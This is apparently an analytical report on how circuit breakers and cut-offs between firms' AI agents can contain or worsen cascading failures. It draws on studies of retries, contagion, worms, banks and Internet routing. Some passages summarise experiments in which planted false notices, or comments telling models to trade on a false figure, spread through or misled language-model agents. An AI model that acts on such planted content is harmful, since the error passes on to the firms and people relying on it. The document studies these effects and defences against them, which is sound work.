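Retrying was worse than not retrying in every case, even with the delays that cloud providers recommend. Retries took queue places from new requests and used processing time before they failed, and many had no chance of success. Yet peak load rose to only 1.18 to 1.34 times normal, far below the 10.3 times that the formula gives for the worst fault. Mehan and Saluja attribute the gap mainly to queues that fill up and turn requests away. The full queues are puzzling, because 1.34 times the normal load is 670 requests a second, well within each service's stated capacity. The faults presumably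 also slowed the services down.

Circuit breakers removed almost all of the extra load. With a breaker that opened at a 50% failure rate and stayed open for 30 seconds, peak load was between 1.00 and 1.03 times normal. Success rates were within about a percentage point of the adaptive budget's, and so were close to those with no retries. In this simulation, the breakers undid the harm that retries had caused, but a firm that never retried would have done about as well.

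The adaptive retry budget is Mehan and Saluja's own proposal. Each service starts with a budget of 0.2, or 20% of its normal load, and tracks its running failure rate. When a request fails, the service retries it with a probability equal to the remaining budget or the current success rate, whichever is smaller, and each retry uses a little of the budget. Once a second, the service halves the budget if more than 30% of requests are failing, or adds 0.1 (up to the original 0.2) if fewer than 5% are. With failures at 60%, the chance of a retry falls from 20% to 2.5% within three seconds.

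A service whose queue is over 80% full, or whose processor is over 90% busy, also sends its callers an "overloaded" signal. The callers then stop retrying and cut their budgets without waiting to record their own failures. A retailer could run the first part of this scheme from its own records, but the signal is useful only if the supplier sends it honestly. Mehan and Saluja concede that breakers are simpler and matched the scheme on success rates. But they argue that the budget reduces traffic gradually, while a breaker that repeatedly trips and resets can make the load swing up and down.

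The study simulated a single chain at half capacity, with the same retry settings throughout. Separate firms would have a mixture of settings. The chain also had no second supplier, so a caller that gave up had nowhere else to send its requests.

### A storm against a limit of 15 a minute

A real retry storm between firms shows how much one caller can fix alone. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested a gateway that switches conversations to another language-model provider when the main one fails. Both authors work for Metriqual, which makes such a gateway. They ran 100 conversations at once, and one fallback provider was Google's Gemini on a free plan that accepted 15 requests a minute.

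Google's service accepted a few requests and refused the rest. Each refused caller waited exactly two seconds before retrying, so they all retried at once. A hundred callers retrying every two seconds make 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The limit never had time to reset, and the gateway eventually ran out of network connections and crashed. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a retry storm, from the same testing campaign, that began with one brief server error, after which a quarter of requests failed permanently.

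Changing only the callers solved the problem. After each refusal, a caller roughly doubled its wait before retrying (about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds) and added a random fraction of a second, so the callers no longer retried at the same time. The crashes stopped, and 750 switches between providers went through without a dropped connection.

However, those 750 switches went to Anthropic, not to Google's free plan, so they don't show that the delays alone would have been enough. Longer delays also don't add capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take almost seven minutes, but five retries with these delays end after about half a minute, so most of the 100 conversations would still have failed, though without crashing the gateway. A retailer whose only backup supplier is small would have the same problem.

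### Errors that spread as content

Delays and retry limits do nothing about a supplier's agent that reads bottles as cases. The wrong message has to arrive only once. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false claim spreads among agents that read each other's output. In each round, an agent that has accepted the claim passes it to each of its readers with probability β. An agent that has accepted the claim drops it again with probability δ. While few agents have accepted it, the claim gains ground if:

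β × ρ > δ

ρ is the network's spectral radius, a measure of how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads *k* others, ρ equals *k*. In a test with five agents that all read each other, ρ was 4, and the values that best fit the results were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. βρ was therefore 1.48, about 60 times δ.

The formula can mislead for supply chains. In a one-way chain nothing flows back to earlier agents, so ρ is zero and the formula predicts no growth. But a claim can still travel the whole chain without multiplying. When Xie and colleagues planted a codeword in a one-way chain of five agents, it reached 92% of them on average. The researchers describe the formula as a heuristic for early analysis, and for a chain of firms β matters more.

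The main experiment tested teams of three or four agents built with six popular frameworks. One agent in each team received a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five frameworks, every agent came to repeat the notice or rely on it. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but that didn't reliably stop the spread.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks, a coordinator passed work to the other agents. An error planted with the coordinator reached every agent in both, while an error planted with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one and 15.9% in the other. A carrier that serves every supplier in a market is in a similar position to the coordinator, so the links next to it should have the most sensitive breakers. Later corrections also allowed more contaminated work. A correction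 at the second step came after an average of one round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth step came after an average of 3.9 rounds.

### Detection without blocking

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that splits each message between agents into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the defence holds back the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence. Claims that are new but contradict nothing confirmed either go through with a warning or get a further check, depending on the mode.

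The fastest mode kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs and the strictest in 94%, compared with 32% when the agents just reviewed their own messages before sending them. Each good result took longer, at 150 seconds in the fastest mode and 218 in the strictest, compared with 92 for self-review. The strictest mode also processed more than four times as much text as self-review.

When Xie and colleagues kept the detection but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, barely more than the 2.2% with no defence. This is good evidence that breakers work better than alerts alone. A firm that detects a faulty counterparty but keeps trading with it while investigating may get almost no protection.

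In tests, a guard that replaced an entire message if any of it looked unsafe kept the error out of the final result in 79% of runs. But only 11% of runs produced a usable result without the error, compared with 88% to 93% for the claim-by-claim defence. A breaker that covers a whole firm has the same weakness as the guard, because it blocks usable work along with the errors.

A retailer that checked its suppliers' messages this way would have less to compare them with, because the defence in the experiment kept one record of confirmed claims for the whole team. The defence may also only have slowed the error's spread. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks with a coordinator, the defence's fastest mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents with the error from 80% to 18%. But the fitted value of δ was zero, so by the formula the claim was still spreading when the task ended, and firms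 that trade every day have no such end point.

### When a cascade dies out

A simpler calculation gives the performance that breakers would need. Suppose a faulty firm would pass its fault to *m* other firms if nobody had breakers. Each of those firms opens its link in time with probability *q*. On average, the fault then reaches m(1 − q) new firms, each of which can pass it on in the same way. The cascade dies out if:

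m(1 − q) < 1, or equivalently q > 1 − 1/m

For *m* = 4, *q* must exceed 0.75. At *q* = 0.8, each faulty firm infects 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 others on average. One original fault leads to 0.8 further faulty firms, then 0.64, then 0.512, and so on. With the original firm, the sum is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 firms. The table shows how quickly the requirement rises with *m*:

| Firms infected without breakers (*m*) | *q* must exceed | Average total at *q* = 0.8 | Average total at *q* = 0.9 |
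|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.7 firms | 1.3 firms |
| 4 | 0.75 | 5 firms | 1.7 firms |
| 5 | 0.8 | No finite average | 2 firms |
| 8 | 0.875 | No finite average | 5 firms |

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. With *m* = 4 and *q* = 0.8, the fault reaches no other firm 41% of the time, but in about 11% of cases more than ten firms end up with it. A *q* of 0.7 is too low to contain faults reliably, but about 60% of them still die out by chance. The rest keep spreading until they run out of firms to infect.

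The value of *q* depends on speed as well as accuracy. If a retailer's monitoring recognises 90% of faulty suppliers, but only 80% of those before the retailer has acted on a bad message, *q* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is too low to stop a cascade when *m* = 4.

There is little evidence on *m* for agents. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false answer with one of six agents and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. The average was 0.67 with two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, always a third of those exposed. The design largely fixed that share, because each agent knew how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and only two of the six had a source less reliable than the report. The experiment therefore supports the idea that more links raise *m*, but it is weak evidence of the value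 to expect between firms.

Niu and colleagues also proved that extra links needn't raise *m* if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours. A retailer that adds suppliers may be no more dangerous if it splits the same orders among them, but it probably is more dangerous if it sends every request to all of them.

Xie and colleagues' results give a rough idea of *q*. Their fastest mode reduced β by 83% in LangGraph and by 81% in AutoGen, where all agents share one conversation. If firms could reduce the spread by as much, *q* would be just over 0.8, which is enough for *m* = 4 but not for *m* = 8.

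A breaker also has an advantage over a filter that checks each message separately. Suppose a faulty supplier sends five bad messages, either device has an 80% chance of catching each one, and any message that gets through does the damage. The filter must catch all five, which happens only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A breaker that opens at the first catch and stays open needs to catch only the first message, which happens 80% of the time.

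### Lessons from computer worms

The same mathematics applies to worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) uses it to design a defence in which each computer may contact only a fixed number of different addresses, over weeks or months, before it needs a thorough check. This defence is purely local and doesn't have to detect anything.

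One study modeled how Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours in 2001, would have spread if each computer could contact only a limited number of addresses. Code Red tried addresses at random, and only about one in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer. With a cap of 10,000 addresses, each infected computer would infect fewer than one other on average. If ten computers were infected at the start, the total would stay below 360 with a probability of 99%. At a research laboratory with 1,645 computers, the busiest contacted about 4,000 addresses in a month, so the cap wouldn't have interfered with normal work there.

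Agents are much harder to contain because they contact chosen partners that expect to hear from them. In the undefended LangGraph and AutoGen teams that Xie and colleagues examined, an error crossed a link with a probability of 0.26 to 0.42 per round. At those rates, a firm with more than two or three counterparties would pass the error to more than one of them on average. Most firms couldn't accept a cap that low, so they need breakers that respond to evidence of a fault.

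Gaps in coverage could also let a cascade continue. In *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004) designed devices that sit throughout an organisation's network and block any computer that appears to be searching for others to infect. The devices could stop such a computer after fewer than ten attempts. But a single infected computer outside their coverage, trying ten addresses a second, could search a network of 65,536 addresses in under two hours. The researchers therefore considered complete deployment necessary.

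Nobody can require every firm in a market to install breakers, as an organisation can across its own network. If only a share *a* of firms have breakers, scattered at random, the condition for stopping a cascade becomes m(1 − aq) < 1. With *m* = 4 and *q* = 0.8, about 94% of firms need breakers. Raising *q* to 0.9 lowers the share to about 83%. Firms with good breakers therefore help protect firms without any, but only while nearly all firms have them.

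### What the condition assumes

The calculation treats each breaker's success as independent of the others'. Suppose all firms buy the same monitoring software, which catches the same 80% of faults at every firm. The average *q* is still 0.8, but the other 20% of faults spread as if there were no breakers. In a market of 1,000 firms, one of those faults could reach nearly all of them, and the average across all faults would be about 200 firms instead of five. Firms whose agents run on the same language model may well miss the same faults too. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a similar threshold for unsafe behaviour that spreads between agents, and warn that shared causes of failure and repeated contacts can shift it.

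The condition also assumes that *m* stays the same after a breaker trips. A retailer that cuts off one supplier will usually send its orders to another, which adds load and may create new links for the fault to cross.

Finally, the calculation counts only faulty firms, so it leaves out the harm done when a breaker trips. If every firm cut every link, the condition would hold for any value of *m*, but no orders would go through. The easiest way to raise *q* is to make breakers more sensitive, which also cuts off more healthy counterparties. Links to them can carry corrections as well as errors. In an example from Niu and colleagues, each agent's information is right 65% of the time, and an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time.

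## How can breakers that each protect their owner make a cascade worse?

When a retailer cuts off one supplier and orders from another, other firms' breakers may react to the change. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, in which parts of a system that would each settle down on their own can keep unsettling one another once connected. Firms' breakers could do this in several ways, though each needs conditions that a given market may not meet.

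### Orders that move elsewhere

Suppose three equal suppliers each work at 70% of capacity. If every retailer cuts off one of them, its orders move to the other two, which now face 3 × 70 ÷ 2 = 105% of what they can handle. In general, *n* equal suppliers can lose one without overload only if:

utilisation ≤ (n − 1) ÷ n

Two suppliers can run at up to 50%, three at 67% and ten at 90%.

In an example from Google, server cluster A handles 1,000 requests a second. When cluster B fails, A receives 1,200, and its servers start to crash or miss deadlines. A then handles well below 1,000, so more than the extra 200 requests fail each second. Google also warns about load balancers that avoid any server that has returned errors, because a few errors take a server out of use and shift its share of requests to the remaining servers. A retailer's breaker does the same when it cuts off a supplier and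 the retailer's requests move to the remaining suppliers.

Breakers can also create a shortage. Suppose each of the three suppliers can fill 100 orders an hour and receives 70. A fault cuts the first supplier's capacity to 30. Together they can still fill 230 orders an hour, and the retailers need only 210. But the first supplier now fails 40 of its 70 orders, or 57%, so breakers with a 50% threshold trip. That removes its remaining capacity, and the other two can fill only 200 of the 210 orders. If the retailers had moved only the 40 orders that the first supplier couldn't fill, the other two would have run at 90% of capacity.

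However, an overload of 5% may not spread. If each remaining supplier fills 100 orders and promptly refuses the other five, only one request in 21 fails, and a breaker with a 50% threshold stays closed. The overload spreads only if it makes a supplier fail far more requests than the excess, as in Google's example. Suppliers can therefore stop the spread without their customers' help by load shedding, which means refusing some requests so that they can serve the rest.

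Spare capacity also stops the cascade. In Google's planning example, each cluster breaks at 5,000 requests a second and the peak load is 19,000. Four clusters would be enough, but Google calls for six so that four remain if two fail. The six would run at 63% of capacity even at the peak, and a supplier that competes on price may not want to pay for that. Many orders can also wait. A retailer with two weeks of stock doesn't have to send its orders to another supplier that day.

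### Refusals that trip the next breaker

When a firm's breaker opens, the firm refuses some of its customers' orders, and the customers' own breakers may count those refusals as failures. Suppose 60% of a supplier's orders need a carrier, customers collect the rest, and every breaker in the market opens when half of requests fail. If the carrier starts to fail half its bookings, 30% of the supplier's orders fail, which is too few to open its customers' breakers. But the supplier's own breaker opens, and the supplier then refuses every order that needs the carrier, or 60% of the total. If the customers' breakers count these refusals as failures, they open too and block even the orders that customers would have collected.

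| Stage | Share of the supplier's orders that fail |
|---|---|
| The carrier fails half its bookings | 30% |
| The supplier's breaker opens against the carrier | 60% |
| The retailers' breakers open against the supplier | 100% |

The retailers' breakers would have stayed closed at 30%, but the supplier's breaker pushed the figure past their threshold. When the retailers' breakers opened, customers lost even the orders they would have collected themselves. The breaker of a shopping agent that relies on one of the retailers could trip next.

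The cascade stops at any firm that depends only lightly on the one that is failing. If 40% of the supplier's orders needed the carrier, the retailers would see a 40% failure rate and keep buying. A second carrier would also stop the cascade. So would a clear reason for each refusal, because a retailer's breaker could ignore "no transport today" and let the retailer keep sending orders for collection. Google recommends a specific error code for overload so that callers know to back off. Between firms, such codes help only if both interpret them the same way.

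### Banks that call in their loans

*Complexity, Concentration and Contagion* (Gai, Haldane and Kapadia, 2011) models how far a chain of withdrawals can spread among banks that lend to each other without collateral. A bank that runs short of cash protects itself by calling in its loans to other banks. Each of those banks then loses funding and may have to call in its own loans.

In the simplest version, every bank has borrowed 15% of its balance sheet in equal parts from *z* other banks. It also holds 2% in cash or assets as good as cash. If one lender withdraws, the borrower loses 15 ÷ *z* percent. It can't cover the loss from its own cash if:

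15 ÷ z > 2, or equivalently z < 7.5

Dividing the same borrowing among more lenders makes each withdrawal easier to absorb. When one lender withdraws, a bank with five lenders loses 3%, runs short and calls in its own loans. All banks in this version are alike, so the withdrawals spread through the whole system. A bank with ten lenders loses 1.5% and pays it from cash, so the chain stops at the first step.

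A common shock can raise this tipping point. Banks also borrow against securities, and lenders advance less than the securities are worth by a margin called the haircut. In the model, each bank has pledged securities worth 10% of its balance sheet, so a rise in the haircut from 10% to 20% costs it cash worth 1% of its balance sheet, half of what it holds. The tipping point rises to 15 ÷ 1 = 15, and the bank with ten lenders is no longer safe.

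Gai and colleagues then simulated 250 banks with random links. In the version without the common shock, contagion occurred when banks had an average of up to about 20 lenders, though it became less likely above 7.5. Once contagion took hold, it always spread to the whole network. When a few banks had far more links than the rest, a shock to the best-connected lender made contagion almost certain across a very wide range of average lender numbers. Gai and colleagues attribute this to a network externality, in which a bank that hoards cash ignores the effect on other banks.

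The banks in the model withdraw because they are short of cash themselves, regardless of their borrowers' condition. A breaker normally responds to signs of trouble at the counterparty. The closest parallel among firms would be a supplier that gets into difficulty and stops giving credit to all its retailers, including the healthy ones.

Larger reserves weaken the effect. With 3.5% in cash instead of 2%, the tipping point in the simple formula is about 4.3 lenders. Partial withdrawal also weakens it. In one simulation, contagion became much less likely when a bank withdrew only its shortfall plus half of its remaining loans. A breaker that refuses every call resembles full withdrawal, while a lower order limit resembles partial withdrawal.

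Real banking networks may also be more resilient than the model's. According to the review *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), simulations based on real interbank networks typically find little contagion. But that research mostly traces losses from defaults and, as Gai and colleagues point out, largely ignores withdrawals of funding. They also report that banks widely hoarded cash during the crisis of 2007–08. The effect is therefore real, but a simulation of 250 banks with identical liabilities can't reliably show how large it is.

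### Breakers that test at the same moment

Breakers can prevent a recovery even after the original fault has gone if they all test at once. Suppose a supplier can handle 200 requests a second. It has 3,000 retailers, and each sends a request every 30 seconds, so the normal load is 100 a second. The supplier becomes overloaded and sends every retailer an error reply telling it to try again at 12:10, which the retailers' breakers do. Each breaker allows four seconds for a test call and closes after three successes in a row.

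At 12:10:00 the supplier receives 3,000 test calls, which take it 15 seconds to answer. Only the first 800 get a reply within four seconds. Those 800 retailers immediately send a second test, which joins the back of the queue and times out. No breaker closes, so the supplier fills no orders even though it has fully recovered. It works through the abandoned tests until about 12:10:19, then sits idle for 45 seconds until the next wave arrives and goes much the same way.

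Google's cloud had a similar problem on 12 June 2025. According to Google's account, which the booking-software company Ventrata reproduced on its status page, copies of a program called Service Control restarted in the larger regions and all called the same database at once, because the program had no randomised delay between attempts. The calls overloaded the database, so Google had to slow down the restarts. Recovery in one region took up to about two hours and 40 minutes.

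Services that crash under load are the hardest to bring back. In another of Google's examples, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 doesn't help, because by then only a few servers are running. If a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. Servers that have just started may also be slower than usual.

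Breakers test at the same moment only if they share a trigger, which in the example was the supplier's instruction to return at 12:10. If each breaker had tripped on its own record of failed calls, the trips and the tests would have been scattered over time. A random extra wait of up to a minute would have cut the first tests to 50 a second, a quarter of what the supplier can handle. Each retailer can add this wait without asking anyone, but it helps the supplier only if most retailers do the same.

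### Failures that outlast their cause

A metastable failure is a bad state that sustains itself after the shock that caused it has gone. The usual example is a retry storm, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate with a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and clients that send 30. The clients resend each request every four steps until it is answered. The server catches up after a short surge, but after a longer one the backlog keeps growing, even though the clients are back to sending 30 new requests per step.

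The server can handle only five extra requests per step. Twenty unanswered requests, each repeated every four steps, add five per step, so with more than twenty, work arrives faster than the server can do it. The server also spends more and more of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered, so fewer new requests get through and the clients send still more repeats.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a similar case with random arrivals. The server could handle 10 requests a second on average and normally received 9.5. Clients gave up after nine seconds and retried up to three times. When the load rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, the queue filled up. It was still full 600 seconds after the load returned to normal, because a queue of 90 requests takes nine seconds to clear, so a new request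 behind it times out before the server reaches it.

Alvaro and colleagues varied one setting at a time and found the trap only within a narrow range, at loads between 9 and 10.5 requests a second and at time limits between 5 and 10 seconds. At lower loads the server recovered by itself, and at higher loads it was overloaded even without a surge. The trap did not occur without retries. A supplier could avoid it by keeping spare capacity or by refusing requests before its queue gets long.

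Breakers can also end this kind of failure. In the simulation, the server recovered quickly when new requests were cut from 9.5 to 8 a second, a reduction of 16%. If a supplier's customers were all the same size, about one in six could achieve that reduction by tripping their breakers and holding back their orders.

In a second case from Farahbakhsh and colleagues, cut-offs prolonged a failure. A gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users had a program that kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal. If a server stopped signalling, the program treated it as crashed, put it to sleep and woke an idle one. But overloaded servers also stopped signalling, and waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep. After several servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and missed their signals. The program put them to sleep before their replacements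 were ready. The replacements then became overloaded and stopped signalling too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling, even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Retailers could produce the same swing between two suppliers. Suppose each supplier can fill 100 orders an hour and receives 60. A brief fault at supplier A trips every retailer's breaker, and supplier B receives all 120 orders. B fails most of them, so the breakers against B trip. By then the breakers against A have closed, and A receives all 120. Together the suppliers can fill 200 orders an hour, but the retailers keep sending all 120 to one supplier at a time. The swing fades if the retailers' timers differ, because some return to A while others are still buying from B, and the load evens out.

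In both cases from Farahbakhsh and colleagues, every part does something sensible for itself. A client repeats a request to get it answered, and the gaming platform's program replaces a server that appears to have crashed. They define a metastable fault as a cycle in which each part's reaction can set back the next part, and they prove that a metastable failure can't happen without such a cycle. A cycle doesn't always lead to a failure, because the parts also help each other recover, and the outcome depends on which reactions take effect first.

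The proof suggests testing each pair of connected parts for harmful reactions, then looking for cycles among the pairs. But this check can miss a cycle that runs through a part nobody thought to include. In one cited incident, an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, and a temperature controller put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. In a market of agents, the missing part might be a carrier that two rival suppliers both use without knowing that they share it.

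The remedies change the order of events. Clients can wait longer after each failed attempt, which gives the server time to clear its backlog. A better remedy is for the server to keep new requests and repeats in separate queues and answer the new ones first, which avoids the extra waiting. For the gaming platform, Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a program that wakes the replacement immediately but waits before putting the silent server to sleep. This delay must be longer than the time needed to wake a server plus the time the program waits for a signal. If those are 60 and 10 seconds, the silent server stays active for more than 70 seconds. They proved that this stops the swings, provided the crashes eventually end and overload disappears as soon as enough servers are active.

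A retailer could likewise start buying from a new supplier before it fully cuts off a slow one. The delay would be dangerous if the old supplier were sending the wrong goods, because the retailer would keep placing bad orders.

### Breakers that trip for the same wrong reason

The swings and shortages are worst when many breakers trip together, which a shared error can cause even when the counterparty is healthy. In the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025, AWS traced more than eight hours of connection errors at some load balancers to failures in their health checks. *How a DNS Glitch Triggered a Global AWS Outage, an In-Depth Analysis* (Chakraborty, 2025) explains that new machines came online before their network settings had reached them. The checks marked healthy machines as unhealthy, and the load balancers kept removing them and putting them back.

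AWS's response, which InfoQ (2025) quotes, was to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A retailer could set a similar rule, such as never cutting off more than one of its three suppliers without a person's approval. But two of them may really be faulty, and the retailer would then keep using one of those until someone approved cutting it off.

Firms that use AI agents have another source of shared error. Agents that run on similar language models may make the same mistake on the same day and trip breakers across the market. Breakers that use a language model to judge messages may also misjudge the same message. Several recent studies suggest that choosing models from different companies protects less than one would hope.

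*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

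A firm that asks several models whether to trip a breaker won't necessarily make a better decision, because a large majority could choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

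These studies tested exam questions and forecasts. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested the trading decisions of seven models in 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated among more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but 21 pairs of models are too few to rule out an effect.

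Their formula for the risk that remains when many agents act together also works for breakers. Suppose each of *N* retailers has a probability *p* of falsely tripping against a supplier, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. The share of retailers that trip then has this variance:

p(1 − p) × [(1 − ρ) ÷ N + ρ]

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the number of retailers grows, and the second doesn't. With *p* at 5%, the share that trips is 5% on average in every case below, but its standard deviation differs greatly:

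| Correlation between retailers | 20 retailers | 1,000 retailers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 15.8 percentage points | 15.4 percentage points |

If 1,000 customers' breakers tripped independently, their supplier would almost always lose between 3% and 7% of them, which it could plan for. If the trips had a correlation of 0.5, the supplier would usually lose very few customers but occasionally lose a large share at once, and the displaced orders would then overload its competitors. Nobody has measured this correlation for breakers. In the trading experiment, adding more models could remove only about half of a single model's variance.

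Agreement is useful when the shared judgement is correct, since a faulty supplier should lose all its customers quickly. Ross and colleagues found that agreement could help or harm in a simulated market. With accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. They then gave every model eight comments a round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25–30% too high. When only language models were trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. This was a severe test, because the comments included instructions to trade on the lower figure and each market contained copies of only one model. But many firms' agents could make a similar error if they relied on the same false report about a supplier.

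Most breakers apply fixed rules to error and timeout counts, so the language model evidence doesn't apply to them directly. They can still trip together if their owners use the same library with its default settings. Breakers that rely on a firm's own records, such as warehouse stock counts, should be less likely to trip together.

### Deals lost to false trips

Trips needn't come together to do harm. If a deal needs several links and each may be wrongly open at the breaker, the chance of losing the deal adds up along the chain. With a share *f* of links wrongly cut off and *L* links in the chain:

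share of deals lost = 1 − (1 − f)^L

When *f* = 5% and *L* = 4, the loss is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, even though every firm in the market is healthy.

| Links wrongly cut off | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 10% | 19% | 34% | 57% |

Breakers that wrongly cut off trading partners fragment the network, and no firm can see the full extent of this. A retailer that wrongly cuts off one supplier in 20 may think its breakers are working well, because it doesn't see the deals that fail further along the chain. The firms that lose those deals will look for other partners, so fragmentation can also shift load onto those partners.

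Whether 5% is realistic depends on how long false trips last. The detector that checked 200 counterparties every hour would wrongly cut off each one about nine times a year. If a person restored the link after eight hours each time, it would be down for about 70 hours a year, or 0.8% of the time. A four-link deal would then fail about 3% of the time. For a link to be down 5% of the time, each false trip would have to last about two days. That is possible if staff have to investigate before they restore a link, and likely over a long weekend.

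Alternative partners reduce the loss much further. Suppose each of the four steps has two possible partners, and each link is wrongly cut off 5% of the time. If the false trips are independent, both links at a step are down only 0.25% of the time, and the share of deals lost falls from 19% to 1%. But if the second link is down half the times the first is, the loss is almost 10%.

Kim and colleagues measured how much correlation can weaken such alternatives in a simulated job market. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With the language models, around 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, so not all the agreement was error. Similarly, a healthy supplier that several models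 misjudge in the same way would have many possible customers but few that would deal with it.

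## What happened when independent Internet networks used breakers on each other?

Most of the evidence so far on how breakers interact comes from simulations or from systems with a single owner. The Internet is a real case with many owners. It has more than 70,000 networks, run by almost as many organisations (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020, *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*). Many of these organisations compete with each other, and no central authority controls how their networks connect. Since the mid-1990s, some networks have used automatic cut-offs against their neighbours.

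Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour that uses the route adds its own number to the path and passes the announcement on, so an announcement lists every network along the way. A network that receives several paths to the same addresses picks one and announces only that one. If it loses that path, it announces its next choice, or sends a withdrawal if it has no other. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) sets the format of these messages, but each network decides which ones to accept.

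### A penalty for every change

A faulty link may repeatedly fail and recover, which engineers call flapping. News of each change can spread across the whole Internet, and every router it reaches has to recalculate its routes. In the mid-1990s this work overloaded many routers, so operators and router makers designed a defence called route flap damping.

A router with damping keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. Under the default settings of Cisco, a large router maker, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points and a change of path adds 500. The score halves every 15 minutes. When it passes 2,000, the router suppresses the route, which means that it neither uses the route nor passes it on. When the score falls below 750, the router starts using the route again. If no more changes arrive, the wait is:

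minutes until reuse = 15 × log₂(score ÷ 750)

Suppose a neighbour withdraws a route three times, two minutes apart, and restores it each time. The first withdrawal raises the score to 1,000, which is too low to trip the breaker. The second raises it to 1,912. The third raises it to 2,743, which trips the breaker, and the router ignores the route for about 28 minutes.

Damping is therefore a circuit breaker that covers one route from one neighbour. It needs no test calls, because the neighbour keeps sending updates while the router suppresses the route. But those updates also raise the route's score, so they can prolong the suppression. Cisco's default settings limit suppression to an hour.

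### One failure that looked like four

*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that damping could cut off a route that had failed only once. In the paper's example, networks 1 to 5 all connect to each other, and network X connects only to network 5. Network 1 loses its link to a destination and tells the other four.

Network 5 doesn't give up on the destination immediately, because network 2 told it earlier that it could reach the destination through network 1. Network 5 can't tell that the same failure has broken this path too. It switches to the path through network 2 and tells X. Networks 2, 3 and 4 are making the same mistake about each other, so network 5 hears of longer and longer paths, none of which work. A standard timer makes it wait 30 seconds between announcements to X. With Cisco's settings, X keeps this score:

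| Time | Path that network 5 announces to X | Points added | X's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 5, 2, 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 30 seconds | 5, 2, 3, 1 | 500 | 989 |
| 60 seconds | 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 | 500 | 1,466 |
| Just after 60 seconds | None (withdrawal) | 1,000 | 2,466 |

X suppresses the route. Even if network 1 repairs its link after five minutes and announces the route again, X won't use it for about another 22 minutes, and X has no other way to reach the destination. The five networks in the middle stay connected even though they are closer to the fault, because the route each gets directly from network 1 has failed only once.

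In simulations, the delay grew with the number of interconnected networks until it reached the one-hour limit. With damping off, the route came back in less than 30 seconds. Damping added a long delay only when the route was repaired quickly. In the group of five, an outage of more than 1,600 seconds led to no extra delay, because X's score had fallen below 750 by the time the route returned.

More connections didn't always make false suppression more common. Mao and colleagues also simulated a chain of networks that all connected to one hub, and false suppression almost disappeared once the chain had more than 12 networks. In a layout copied from part of the real Internet, it occurred in 11 of 50 runs. Public routing records for a single day contained 8,533 cases of the pattern that can trigger false suppression, in which a neighbour announces at least four increasingly long paths before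 withdrawing the route. Bush, Griffin and Mao (2002), in *Route flap damping*, then confirmed the effect on the live Internet by announcing and withdrawing a test route at known times.

### Timers that restarted each other

In *Timer Interaction in Route Flap Damping* (2005), Zhang, Pei and colleagues attributed only 30% of the delay after a single failure to false suppression. The rest came from the way the routers' breakers closed.

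When a router starts using a route again, it usually announces the change to its neighbours. Their routers treat the announcement as another sign of instability and add points to their own scores for the route. A router that was about to restore the route then has to wait longer, and when it does restore it, its own announcement can delay others.

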